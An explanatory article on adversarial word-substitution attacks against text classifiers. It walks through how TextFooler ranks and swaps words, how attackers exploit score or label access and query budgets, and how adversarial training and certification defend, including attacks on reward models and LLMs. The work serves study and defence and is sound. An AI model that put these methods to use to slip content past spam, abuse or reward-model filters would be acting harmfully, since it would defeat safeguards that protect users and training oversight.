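# Can a text classifier be made fool-proof against word-level attacks?

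## Text classifiers, word-level attacks and four standards of robustness

A text classifier is a program that reads a text and assigns it one label from a fixed list. Examples include spam filters and systems that sort news stories by topic, flag abusive comments or mark film reviews as positive or negative. Engineers build modern classifiers from texts that people have already labelled, rather than writing rules by hand. A training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the program until its answers mostly agree with those labels.

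These programs have a well-known weakness. Replacing a few words in a favourable review with near-synonyms may flip the label to negative, although any reader would still call the review favourable. A word-level attack searches for replacements that change the classifier's label but preserve the text's meaning. Researchers call the altered text an adversarial example. Spammers and people who post abuse could use such examples to get past filters.

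Xue and Roshan (2024) reported in *Accuracy of TextFooler black box adversarial attacks on 01 loss sign activation* that networks built from sign activations, which output only +1 or -1, were much harder to deceive than ordinary networks with TextFooler, a popular word-level attack. They suggested that such networks "could be further developed to create fool proof models" against attacks on text. Whether that hope is reasonable depends largely on what "fool-proof" means, and it can mean at least four different things.

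### From words to numbers

A neural network does arithmetic, so each word has to be converted into a list of numbers, called its embedding or word vector. One widely used set of vectors comes from a method called GloVe, which *A New Pair of GloVes* (Carlson, Bauer and Manning, 2025) describes and updates. The method counts how often each pair of words occurs close together in a very large body of text (within ten words of each other, in the new version) and then fits the vectors to those counts. Words that tend to occur near the same words get vectors that are close together. The vectors in the new release have between 50 and 300 numbers each. They are static, which means that "bank" has the same vector whether it refers to a riverbank or a financial institution. More recent networks compute vectors that depend on the sentence, but Carlson and colleagues still see a use for static vectors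 where data or computing power is limited.

The simplest classifier built on such vectors averages them over the whole text and feeds the average to a small network, which produces a score. If the score is above some threshold, the classifier labels the text "positive". In a 200-word review, replacing one word moves the average by only 1/200 of the difference between the old vector and the new one. But an attacker can choose several replacements that all move the score in the same direction, and if the score starts near the threshold, a small change can be enough to flip the label.

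Attackers can also use embeddings to find synonyms, by looking at each word's neighbours. But "good" and "bad" appear in similar contexts, so their vectors can lie close together, as La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021) point out in *The King is Naked*. Researchers therefore often pick synonyms with a second set of vectors, adjusted to push opposites apart. They still differ on how near a neighbour must be to count as a synonym. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, start from at most eight neighbours per word and use a language model to discard replacements that read badly in the sentence. Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, accept every word whose vector has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the original's, where 1 would mean that the two vectors point in the same direction. A classifier can do well under one of these rules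 and worse under the other.

### What the percentages measure

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test texts, held back from training, that the classifier labels correctly. After-attack accuracy is the share it still labels correctly after an attack has tried to change each text. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), which introduced TextFooler, reports both figures. The attack success rate is the share of originally correctly labelled texts that the attack causes the classifier to mislabel.

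If a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 reviews correctly and an attack flips 720 of those 900, clean accuracy is 90%, after-attack accuracy is 18%, and the attack success rate is 720 out of 900, or 80%. *TextDecepter* (Saxena, 2020) instead uses "attack success rate" to mean the difference between the two accuracies, which here would be 72 percentage points, so success rates from different papers are not always comparable.

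### Robustness as a statement about every allowed text

All these figures describe what happened when somebody ran a particular attack. The formal definition of robustness mentions no attack at all. Write f for the classifier, x for a text and y for its correct label. For each word in x, make a list of the words that may stand in its place, and put the original word on the list too. The substitution set S(x) contains every text that one can build by taking one entry from each list. The classifier is robust at x if

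f(x') = y for all x' in S(x).

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022) use this condition in *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, as do Jia and colleagues and Ye and colleagues in slightly different notation. A single misclassified text in S(x) refutes robustness at x, and anyone can check the refutation by running the classifier once. Proving robustness is harder because the condition must hold for every text in S(x).

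S(x) gets large quickly. If x has ten replaceable words with five synonyms each, every position has six options, counting the original word, and S(x) contains 6^10 = 60,466,176 texts. A computer that classifies a thousand texts a second could classify them all in about 17 hours. Real reviews are longer. For the IMDB collection of film reviews, a standard test set, Jia and colleagues put the median number of allowed variants at 10^31 and the maximum at 10^271. At a billion texts a second, classifying 10^31 of them would take roughly 300 trillion years.

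Capping the number of changed words leaves far fewer texts to check. If the attacker may alter at most two of the ten words, there are 1,176 texts: the original, 10 × 5 = 50 with one change and 45 × 25 = 1,125 with two. Yang and colleagues show that, for any fixed cap, the time an exhaustive check needs grows only polynomially with the length of the text. The exponent is the cap itself, so the check is practical for two or three changes but not for twenty.

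Testing a random sample of variants can miss failures that checking every variant would find. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault. An attacker searches deliberately rather than at random, and needs only one failure.

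The definition requires f(x') = y, where y is the correct label. A weaker condition, f(x') = f(x), requires only that the label stay the same. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Robustness*, call this weaker property stability, and they use a classifier that always gives the same answer to show why it is not enough. A program that prints "positive" for every text is stable on all of them, and every attack on it has a success rate of zero. It is still useless, because on a test set with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, its clean accuracy and after-attack accuracy are both 50%. The condition f(x') = y excludes this program because it mislabels every negative review, even before anyone changes a word.

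Real designs can move partway towards this extreme, because a classifier that responds to fewer words gives an attacker fewer useful words to change. A robustness figure therefore needs the clean accuracy beside it. It should also be compared with 50%, which is what a classifier that always gives the same label scores on a balanced two-label test after any attack.

### What the attacker can see, spend and know

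A claim of robustness also needs a description of the attacker, which security researchers call a threat model. Carlini and colleagues divide it into goals, capabilities and knowledge. The substitution set defines most of the attacker's capabilities. An attacker may want to cause only one kind of error. For example, a spammer wants spam to pass as ordinary mail and has no interest in the reverse.

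A taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), sets out the usual distinctions in how much an attacker knows about the model. With white-box access, the attacker has the whole model, including its internal numbers. They can compute gradients, which measure how the output would respond to a small change in each number of the input, and see which words matter most. With score access, the attacker can only submit texts, but each answer comes with a confidence, such as "positive, 0.93". If replacing a word lowers that figure to 0.81, the attacker knows the replacement helped and keeps it. With label-only access (also called "hard-label" or "decision-based"), the attacker sees only the label. If it is "positive" both before and after a replacement, they cannot tell directly whether the replacement helped.

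Which of these is realistic depends on the system. Saxena observed in 2020 that the language services of Google, Amazon and Microsoft returned confidence scores to customers, whereas users of a social media platform see only the decision of its filter for abusive posts.

The attacker also has a query budget, the number of texts it may submit. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018), which studies images, explains such limits by time and money. It gives the example of a commercial service for detecting indecent pictures, which charged at least $2.40 per thousand queries after the first 2,500. At that price, trying all 60 million variants in the ten-word example would cost about $145,000, so a method that finds a misclassified text in a few hundred queries is useful to an attacker. A bigger budget can only help the attacker,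 and a classifier that withstands an attack of 500 queries may fail against one of 5,000.

An attacker's knowledge of the defence matters separately from what they can see of the model. An adaptive attack is designed by somebody who knows how the defence works and targets its weak points. Carlini and colleagues insist on assuming such an attacker, citing Kerckhoffs' principle, a nineteenth-century rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure even when its design is public. A defender may keep a small secret, such as a fresh random number for each query, if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot work it out from the model's answers.

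This assumption affects the results. Suppose a defender rounds an ordinary classifier's confidence scores to 0 or 1 before showing them. An attack that lowers the score step by step then stops, because small changes in confidence no longer show, and after-attack accuracy rises sharply. But S(x) still contains every misclassified text it did before. Researchers call this false appearance of robustness gradient masking. Someone who knew about the rounding would switch to a label-only method, or would find replacements that fool a similar unprotected classifier and try them on the protected one.

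### Four standards for "fool-proof"

The weakest claim a defender could make is that the classifier survives one named attack. The evidence is that accuracy under that attack, with its particular settings and budget, stays close to the clean accuracy. This is easy to measure and easy for others to repeat. But the result could mean either that S(x) contains few misclassified texts or that this attack is bad at finding them in this classifier. Carlini and colleagues consider this kind of evaluation necessary but of "very limited utility".

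A more demanding standard is survival against adaptive attacks. A defence meets this standard if people who understand it have tried to break it with several different methods, preferably with white-box access, and have failed. Most of the confidence in practical defences rests on such failed attempts, and the strength of this evidence depends on how hard and how skilfully people tried. NIST notes that many defences looked sound under weak attacks and were then broken by stronger ones.

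A certificate is a proof that no text in a stated substitution set changes the correct label, or a statistical guarantee of this with a stated confidence, so it does not depend on anyone's skill. The share of test texts with a valid proof can only understate the share at which the classifier is robust, while after-attack accuracy can only overstate it if the attack stays inside S(x). A certificate covers only the listed synonyms and the texts that somebody checked. As Calzavara and colleagues stress, a proof for one input guarantees nothing about a nearby input that might have been in the test set instead.

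The ordinary sense of the word requires more than any of this, because the classifier must be correct on every rewriting that keeps the meaning. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska give the example of "the movie was good". Robustness to word replacement covers "the film was nice" but not "an enjoyable thriller", which has a different structure and different words. Synonym lists can also include words that change the meaning. If "bad" is on the list for "good", the certificate requires the classifier to label a bad review as good, and a classifier that labelled the sentence correctly would fail the test. A certificate is therefore a step towards correctness on all rewritings only to the extent that its synonym lists are sound.

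This standard is hard even to test, because nobody can list all the rewritings that keep a text's meaning. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska define the oracle that a test would need, which always gives the correct answer on whether a text still fits the task and what its label should be. They describe this oracle as idealised, and in practice people have to make these judgements.

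## TextFooler, the 2019 attack that set the usual test

Xue and Roshan tested their sign-activation networks with TextFooler, which Jin and colleagues published in 2019 along with its code. The attack needs access only to the classifier's output scores, and it is still a common choice. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025), which proposes a way to harden classifiers, tests its method with TextFooler and two other attacks at the default settings of the TextAttack software library. The paper acknowledges that the library has limited support for newer attacks, so TextFooler has probably lasted partly because it is convenient.

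### How the search works

The attack first ranks the words of a text by how much the classifier depends on them. Write F_Y(X) for the classifier's confidence in the correct label Y on the text X. TextFooler deletes one word w, submits what remains, and computes

I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w).

If the deletion changes the label to another label Z, the formula also adds the rise in Z's score, F_Z(X without w) − F_Z(X). With two labels whose scores sum to 1, that rise equals the fall in Y's score, so the formula gives a deletion that flips the label twice the fall in Y's score. After ranking the words, the attack drops common function words such as "the" and "when" from the list, because replacing them tends to ruin the grammar.

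It then works down the ranking, one word at a time:

1. It collects up to 50 neighbours of the word whose cosine similarity to it is at least 0.7, using word vectors adjusted to push opposites apart.
2. It discards neighbours that are a different part of speech.
3. It puts each remaining candidate into the sentence and compares the old and new versions with the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that turns a whole sentence into one vector. Candidates that fall below a similarity threshold drop out.
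4. It submits the surviving versions to the classifier. If any of them flips the label, the attack picks the one most similar to the original sentence and stops. Otherwise it takes the version with the lowest confidence in the correct label, but only if that confidence is lower than before the swap.

Jin and colleagues chose the values 50 and 0.7 by experiment. More neighbours or a lower threshold would give the attack more options but preserve meaning less well. They say the third step compares each candidate with the original text, but their pseudocode compares it with the text as already altered. If the code follows the pseudocode, several small shifts in meaning could add up without any one of them failing the check.

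Take an invented review, "The plot is slow but the acting is superb", which a two-label classifier calls positive with a score of 0.80. Deleting each of the four content words in turn gives these made-up results:

| Deleted word | Positive score without it | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.38 | 0.42 + 0.42 = 0.84 |
| acting | 0.74 | 0.06 |
| plot | 0.79 | 0.01 |
| slow | 0.88 | −0.08 |

The attack starts with "superb". Suppose three candidates survive the filters, with "magnificent" giving a score of 0.81, "great" 0.71 and "splendid" 0.66. None of them flips the label, so the attack keeps "splendid", which has the lowest score, and moves on to "acting". Here "performance" gives 0.61, "playing" 0.47 and "theatrics" 0.44. The last two both flip the label, and the attack selects "playing" because it leaves the sentence closer to the original, even though "theatrics" has the lower score.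 The result is "The plot is slow but the playing is splendid", which the classifier now labels negative and most readers would still take as mild praise. The attack used 16 queries: one for the original, nine for the deletions (the ranking covers function words too) and six for the candidates.

This search is greedy, meaning it settles each word in turn and never goes back, so it can miss two swaps that lower the score only when made together. If it reaches the end of the ranking without flipping the label, the text counts as correctly classified after the attack, even though another combination of allowed words might have worked. The search also relies on small changes in the score after each swap, so the rounded scores described in the previous section would usually stop it.

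### The results of 2019

Jin and colleagues attacked 1,000 randomly chosen test texts from each of five collections. MR has single sentences from film reviews, IMDB has whole film reviews, and Yelp has business reviews. AG's News has short news items on four topics, and Fake News has articles labelled genuine or fake.

They trained three classifiers on each dataset. WordCNN detects patterns in windows of three to five words, and WordLSTM processes the words in order, storing information about earlier ones. Both use static GloVe vectors. BERT, which Google released in 2018, is trained on a large body of unlabelled text and then on the task, and its vector for a word depends on the sentence. The version they tested had 110 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

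| Collection (average words) | WordCNN accuracy, before → after | WordLSTM accuracy, before → after | BERT accuracy, before → after | Words changed, BERT | Queries, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR (20) | 78.0 → 2.8% | 80.7 → 3.1% | 86.0 → 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| IMDB (215) | 89.2 → 0.0% | 89.8 → 0.3% | 90.9 → 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Yelp (152) | 93.8 → 1.1% | 96.0 → 2.1% | 97.0 → 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
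| AG's News (43) | 91.5 → 1.5% | 91.3 → 3.8% | 94.2 → 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Fake News (885) | 96.7 → 15.9% | 94.0 → 16.4% | 97.8 → 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |

BERT's accuracy on IMDB fell far below 50%, the baseline for a balanced two-label set. The attack changed about 13 words in an average review. Its 1,134 queries cost less than three dollars at $2.40 per thousand, the price in the earlier example of a commercial service.

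Most of the damage came from choosing which words to replace. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words but picked the positions at random, BERT scored 68.3% on MR and 80.8% on AG's News, compared with 11.5% and 12.5% under the full attack. The sentence-similarity filter made less difference to the attack's success. Removing it lowered BERT's after-attack accuracy on MR from 11.5% to 6.2%, but also made the altered texts less similar to the originals.

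The altered texts also usually failed to fool models other than the one they were made for. BERT correctly labelled 90.2% of the IMDB reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool WordCNN, and WordCNN correctly labelled 84.1% of those altered to fool BERT. An attacker who can query the target model is therefore much more dangerous than one who has to practise on a different model.

Jin and colleagues asked human judges, two for each task and all native English speakers, to check whether the altered texts kept their meaning. On 100 MR sentences altered to attack WordLSTM, the judges rated the grammar at 4.01 out of 5, against 4.22 for the originals. Their labels for the altered and original versions agreed 92% of the time. Similarity of meaning averaged 0.91, on a scale where "similar" counts as 1, "ambiguous" as 0.5 and "dissimilar" as 0. This is decent evidence about short sentences, but the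 judges saw none of the long reviews. If the changes led people to label some of the remaining 8% differently, the classifier was not clearly wrong to change its label too. The paper also gives examples of bad swaps, such as "testify" for "shows" in a sentence about a man showing ransom money. Later researchers raised stronger doubts about whether the altered texts keep their meaning.

### The same kind of attack on newer models

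All three of those classifiers are now old, and results on newer models vary widely. One of the lowest success rates comes from *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026), which tested TextFooler against ModernBERT, a 2024 redesign of BERT that accepts much longer texts. The attack changed the model's prediction on 15.6% of test items, compared with about 77% of all the IMDB texts for the original BERT.

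The two figures measure different things, though. ModernBERT had to read a question with two long answers and predict which answer people had preferred. It was right about 65% of the time on unaltered texts, compared with about 50% for guessing. One or two words are unlikely to decide a preference between two long answers, whereas "superb" can decide whether a film review reads as positive. The figures also have different bases. The 15.6% is a share of all items, and if the attack only tried those the model had got right, as is usual, it succeeded on about 24% of them. So the experiment shows that TextFooler can do badly on a long-text comparison task, but not that ModernBERT would resist it on film reviews.

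Jahan and colleagues then gave the altered texts to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024. Its accuracy fell from 69.4% to roughly 67.6%, a relative drop of 2.64%. But nobody had tailored these texts to GPT-4o. The 2019 examples carried over poorly from one classifier to another, so a small drop is about what one would expect even if GPT-4o were easy to fool directly.

Language models that state their confidence in words, instead of returning a probability for each label, can be attacked directly. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) adapts TextFooler to do this. The adapted attack deletes each token (a word or piece of a word) in turn and ranks the tokens by how far the stated confidence falls. Other attacks don't use scores at all.

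Direct attacks on smaller language models have worked well. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025) trained ten models to detect hate speech, political bias and gender bias. They then attacked the models with TextFooler and A2T, a faster relative described below in the part on adversarial training. For models trained directly on the task, the average success rate of the two attacks ranged from 35% to 68%. The highest rate was against Gemma 2B, a Google model with two billion parameters, whose accuracy on political bias fell from 70.3% to 22.6%. These tasks are much more like those in the 2019 paper than choosing between two long answers is, and the results are also closer to that paper's.

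Detectors of machine-written text seem to be an exception. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) reports that replacing about a fifth of the words with synonyms barely affected detectors trained on labelled examples. It hurt detectors that measure how probable each word is, because machine text tends to contain probable words and synonyms are usually less probable. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), a greedy word-swap attack on a detector built on RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT, found no worthwhile swap in 49 of 50 texts. The paper infers that the signal is spread across the whole text rather than concentrated in a few words.

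That is plausible, but a greedy search can also fail because the detector's score is so close to its maximum that no single swap changes it noticeably, even if a combination of ten would change the label. An attack that kept swapping words while the score barely moved, or that had access to the detector's gradients, could help distinguish between the two explanations.

Word changes can also cause errors when nobody has searched for the most damaging ones. In *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations*, Ming, Menke and colleagues (2026) studied a program that labels medical papers by study type, such as randomized trial. They replaced every medical term they had identified from chosen categories with a different term of the same kind, such as one cancer with another, and also deleted, inserted and swapped words at random. The study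 type stayed the same, but the program lost 25.4% of its previously correct labels. Substituting true synonyms did less damage. Replacing the medical terms with placeholders in half of the training texts reduced the loss to about 20%.

### Whether larger models are harder to fool

The evidence that larger models are more robust is mixed. In *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) ran a white-box synonym attack on three families of models: Google's T5 and Meta's OPT and Llama. On IMDB, the attack success rate fell from 85% for the smallest T5, with 60 million parameters, to 66% for the largest, with 11 billion. For OPT, it fell from 23% at 125 million parameters to 15% at 13 billion. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama, it was 13%.

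On AG's News the improvement within T5 was much larger, with the attack's success rate falling from 58% to 15%. But on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, the attack's success rate against T5 rose from 73% at 60 million parameters to 94% at 770 million, then fell to 77% at 11 billion.

Model family mattered more than size on the IMDB reviews. The smallest OPT resisted the attack far better than a T5 with 88 times as many parameters. Part of this gap may come from the attack itself. It changed about 4% of the words for the smallest OPT and 9% for the smallest T5, so the search may have stalled on OPT before trying every option.

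In Turbal and colleagues' results, averaged across the three tasks, larger models were no more resistant to attack than smaller ones. The attack success rate was 47% for BERT and 49% for its larger version, and 41% for both sizes of RoBERTa. For GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, it rose from 44% at 117 million parameters to 49% at 1.5 billion, although the researchers trained the largest version with a method that uses less computation because it adjusts only a small set of added parameters.

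*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) makes the widest comparison, testing classifiers with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. Its attacks add a short string of tokens to the end of a text instead of swapping synonyms, so its percentages are not comparable with TextFooler's, but the trends are still informative. In the Pythia family of models, the strongest attack succeeded almost every time on the smallest IMDB classifier and less than 20% of the time on the largest. On spam detection, however, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Larger models generally took more computation to attack, but size alone is an unreliable defence, and results on one task are weak evidence about another.

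### Adversarial training

The main practical defence is adversarial training, which means running an attack on the training texts, giving the altered versions their correct labels, and training on them together with the originals. Jin and colleagues tried a simple version by retraining BERT on altered MR sentences. This raised its after-attack accuracy from 11.5% to 18.7% and the share of words TextFooler had to change from 16.7% to 21.0%, but the classifier still failed on most sentences.

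One obstacle is computing time, because the attack has to run on thousands of training texts, ideally several times as the model changes. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (Yoo and Qi, 2021) introduced a faster attack called A2T ("Attacking to Training"). The defender owns the model and can use its gradients, so A2T ranks all the words in one pass through the network and back, where TextFooler needs one query per word. A2T also uses a smaller network to compare sentences. Attacking 1,000 IMDB reviews took 5,988 seconds with A2T and 17,268 with TextFooler. Yoo and Qi trained each model for one pass over the ordinary data, then for three more passes with fresh altered texts added, equal in number to 20% of the training set.

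They then attacked the BERT models again, with these success rates:

| Attack | IMDB, before → after training | MR, before → after training | Yelp, before → after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 42.9 → 12.7% | 20.9 → 13.2% | 25.4 → 11.5% |
| TextFooler | 85.0 → 66.0% | 91.6 → 90.6% | 55.9 → 57.9% |

Training on A2T's altered texts worked well against A2T itself. Against TextFooler, it helped on IMDB, made almost no difference on MR and made the model slightly more vulnerable on Yelp. Both attacks draw synonyms from the same kind of word vectors, but Yoo and Qi had set strict limits on A2T's replacements, so TextFooler could probably produce altered texts unlike any the model had trained on. Accuracy on unaltered texts rose slightly on all three datasets.

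The table also shows how much an attack's success rate depends on its settings and implementation. The 2019 figures for BERT on Yelp imply that TextFooler succeeded 93% of the time. Yoo and Qi, who trained their own BERT and used the TextAttack version of the attack, got 56% before adding any defence.

They also tested the retrained BERT on 1,000 IMDB reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool the ordinary BERT, and it labelled 94.0% correctly. But when they ran TextFooler against the retrained model itself, the attack succeeded 66.0% of the time. A fixed set of adversarial examples therefore can't measure a defence, and can make it look far better than it is, because an attacker can search for new examples. The GPT-4o result above is weak evidence about GPT-4o for the same reason.

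Adversarial training can do better when it covers the attacker's options more fully. Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, let the training procedure use blends of synonyms as well as actual ones. If a word has allowed substitutes with vectors v_1, ..., v_T (the original word included), the procedure may use any weighted average

w_1 v_1 + ... + w_T v_T, with weights that are at least 0 and sum to 1.

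These averages fill the space between the synonyms, called their convex hull. The procedure can follow gradients through this space towards the blend that hurts the classifier most, which is impossible when it has to jump from word to word. An extra term in the formula favours blends dominated by one real word. On IMDB, this raised the accuracy of an LSTM classifier under a word-level attack called Genetic from 1.0% to 79.0%, and under PWWS, a score-based synonym attack, from 0.2% to 77.1%. Stronger protection somewhat lowered clean accuracy. The result is empirical, because the training searches for harmful blends without proving that it has found the worst one. The training also covers only the substitutes on its list.

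Repeating the cycle of attack and retraining also helps. In Howe and colleagues' experiments, five rounds cut the attack's success rate on several tasks from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds cut it to below 5%. However, training on strings added at the end of a text did not reliably protect any model against strings placed at the beginning. At every model size they tested, when the defender doubled the computation used for training, an attacker could restore the old success rate by less than doubling their own. This advantage was smaller against larger models, and Howe and colleagues think it could eventually reverse if the trend continues.

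Models can seem misleadingly robust when the attacker is allowed to try fewer edits, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) warn in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*. Among other systems, they studied reward models, which score a chatbot's answers so that further training can favour the better ones. Their attack edits an answer that people had rejected until it outscores the one they had chosen. It takes replacement words from a language model that predicts what fits the context, so the edits need not preserve meaning and the attack has more freedom than TextFooler. It can also run for up to 512 steps, with 256 candidates at each. Against a reward model without adversarial training, it succeeded 99.3% of the time and needed 49 steps on average. After a combination of four kinds of adversarial training, it still succeeded 97.0% of the time but needed 83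 steps on average.

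## Whether the altered texts keep their meaning

All the success rates so far rest on the assumption that swapping the words left the correct label unchanged. If a swap did change the correct label, the classifier may have been right to change its answer. Jin and colleagues checked this with two judges per task and were satisfied. Later studies used more judges and more pointed questions, and most reached less favorable conclusions about the attacks. Their findings also seem to contradict each other, mainly because some studies tested whether the meaning survived and others tested only whether the label did.

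### Asking people about the changes

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) took 100 successful adversarial examples for each combination of attack and dataset, and had ten crowdworkers judge each one. The workers saw the original and altered texts side by side, with the differences highlighted, and rated their agreement that the changes preserved the meaning from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28, close to 3 ("not sure"). The Genetic attack's examples averaged 2.70, although the paper that introduced the attack, *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), had reported that people in its own study found the altered texts similar to the originals.

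Part of the gap comes from the wording of the question. Jin and colleagues asked how similar the texts were. Morris and colleagues point out that people tend to call two passages similar when they share most of their words, even if the meaning differs. Morris and colleagues also ran a grammar checker, which found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of Genetic's. Some were mistakes people rarely make, such as "we can appreciative it".

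In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) tested single word swaps instead of whole texts. They collected 100 word pairs from each of four attacks and had ten workers rate each pair, without context, on an agreement scale from 1 to 7. They then showed workers 100 more swaps per attack, each inside a short fragment of text. In this second test, TextFooler's swaps averaged 3.47, and only 24% scored above 5 ("somewhat agree"). Swaps from BAE, which takes its replacements from a language model that fills gaps in sentences, averaged 1.85.

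Most attacks change several words, so Hauser and colleagues estimated how often every swap in an attack would be acceptable. If each swap keeps the meaning with probability q, independently of the others, and p(i) is the share of attacks that change i words, then the share of valid attacks is

p(1)q + p(2)q² + p(3)q³ + ...

If each word change independently has a 24% chance of preserving meaning (q = 0.24), an attack that changes one word is valid 24% of the time, one that changes two words 5.8%, and one that changes three 1.4%. The study estimated that about 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks and 1% of BAE's are valid, and concluded that 96% to 99% of successful attacks do not preserve meaning.

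That is a severe test, because one poor swap makes the whole text fail even if it changes only a trivial detail. Crowdworkers are also imperfect judges. In a trial run, many agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserved the meaning, so Hauser and colleagues had to add a note that a word can fit into the same sentence without preserving its meaning.

### What happens when the thresholds go up

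Morris and colleagues used their workers' ratings to set stricter filters for TextFooler. They raised the minimum cosine similarity between swapped words to 0.9, from a setting they give as 0.5 (the 2019 paper has 0.7). They also required a similarity of 0.98 between whole sentences, measured with a different encoder from TextFooler's, and rejected any swap that introduced a grammatical error. These are the results against BERT:

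| Collection | Meaning score (out of 5), before → after | Attack success rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 → 4.06 | 85.0 → 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 → 3.94 | 93.2 → 5.3% |
| MR | 3.37 → 4.18 | 86.6 → 10.6% |

The word threshold caused most of the drop in success rates. With only the other two filters in place, the rates went back up to between 53% and 87%. Removing the grammar check changed them by about one percentage point or less.

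A low success rate could also mean that TextFooler's greedy search misses the few misclassified texts that remain. Morris and colleagues tried Genetic's more thorough search under the same strict filters on MR. It used over 160 times as many queries and succeeded 12.0% of the time, compared with 10.6% for the greedy search, which is still far below the old figures.

Hauser and colleagues found that TextFooler also scores high because its sentence filter compares each new version of a text with the previous version, as the 2019 pseudocode suggested. When they made the filter compare with the original instead, without changing the thresholds, the success rate against BERT fell from 85% to 25% on AG's News and from 90% to 49% on Yelp. With somewhat stricter thresholds (0.8 for words and 0.9 for sentences), it fell to 7.5% on AG's News and 11.1% on Yelp.

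The words that TextFooler inserts also tend to be rare. On AG's News, the median replacement occurred 18 times in the training texts, compared with 736 times for the median replaced word. BERT may therefore be failing on words that rarely appeared in its training, which is less surprising than failing on common ones. But people also write rare words, so a filter on the open internet has to handle them.

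BERT is still vulnerable. One MR review tells readers to skip the film and buy the soundtrack. Changing "film" to "films" turned BERT's label from negative to positive, though any reader would see the same verdict. High thresholds also reject good swaps, since Hauser and colleagues' workers accepted some replacements that scored well below 0.9. An attacker who chose synonyms by hand could use those replacements.

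### Same meaning or same label

A classifier only has to get the label right, and many changes in meaning don't affect the correct label. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) describes an attack on an AG's News story that replaced "Congress" with "Senate", which changes what the story reports but not what kind of story it is. A word change can also keep the meaning but affect the correct label. Morris and colleagues imagine a program that sorts passages into modern and Early Modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" could have this effect.

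Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, showed 378 people a mix of original reviews and reviews altered by nine word-level attacks, all at most 50 words long, and asked whether each was positive or negative. People gave the correct label to 88.8% of the originals and 71.9% of the altered reviews. Since they also mislabelled 11% of the originals, the attacks probably account for about 17 of the 28 percentage points of error on the altered reviews.

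Individual attacks varied widely around the average. People labelled 85.9% of TextFooler's texts correctly, which was not significantly different from their accuracy on the originals. For BAE and CLARE, which both use gap-filling language models, the figure was 55.4%, only slightly better than guessing. A word that fits the gap in "the film was ___" may well mean the opposite of the original word.

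TextFooler's texts were still poor copies. Participants who compared them with the originals rated the preservation of meaning at 2.47 out of 4, and they suspected that a computer had altered 61.5% of TextFooler's texts and 21.4% of the originals. So Hauser and colleagues' 4% and Dyrmishi and colleagues' 85.9% are compatible. On short reviews, most of TextFooler's successes seem to be real mistakes by the classifier, even though the English is often bad.

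Newer attacks have not solved the problem. In *LBA*, Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked ten volunteers to label reviews altered by five attacks that need only the classifier's predicted label, with 50 reviews per attack from each of two collections. On the short MR sentences, the volunteers chose the original label 63% to 70% of the time. On the much longer IMDB reviews, they did so 87% to 91% of the time for four of the attacks and 64% for the fifth. Presumably a long review contains enough other evidence of the writer's opinion to outweigh a few bad word swaps.

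Guo and colleagues also used GPT-4o as a judge. It gave the original label to 61% to 66% of the altered MR sentences, compared with 91.5% of the unaltered ones. GPT-4o is itself a classifier, so a changed label could mean either that the swap changed the sentence's meaning or that it fooled GPT-4o too, and the score doesn't show which. The volunteers' similar figures suggest that changed meaning explains much of the drop, although the two checks used different query budgets.

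*Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports the worst result, from a manual evaluation of its own attack. The attack had scored well on automatic measures, but people judged that 7% of its examples preserved the meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. The paper attributes the changed meanings to the language model the attack uses to fill gaps, and the nonsense to the attack's deletion of words. Nearly all the examples targeted a classifier with adversarial training, which may have forced the attack to make more drastic edits.

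### Ignoring a swap that matters

Bad substitutes also distort the results in the other direction, by rewarding classifiers that fail to notice a real change. In one of Morris and colleagues' examples, TextFooler turned "beautifully articulated portrayals" into "terribly jointed portrayals", and BERT's label went from positive to negative. The word vectors evidently put "terribly" close enough to "beautifully" to pass the filter, perhaps because both can serve to intensify the next word. A simplified pair shows the difficulty:

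A. The cast gives beautifully judged performances.

B. The cast gives terribly judged performances.

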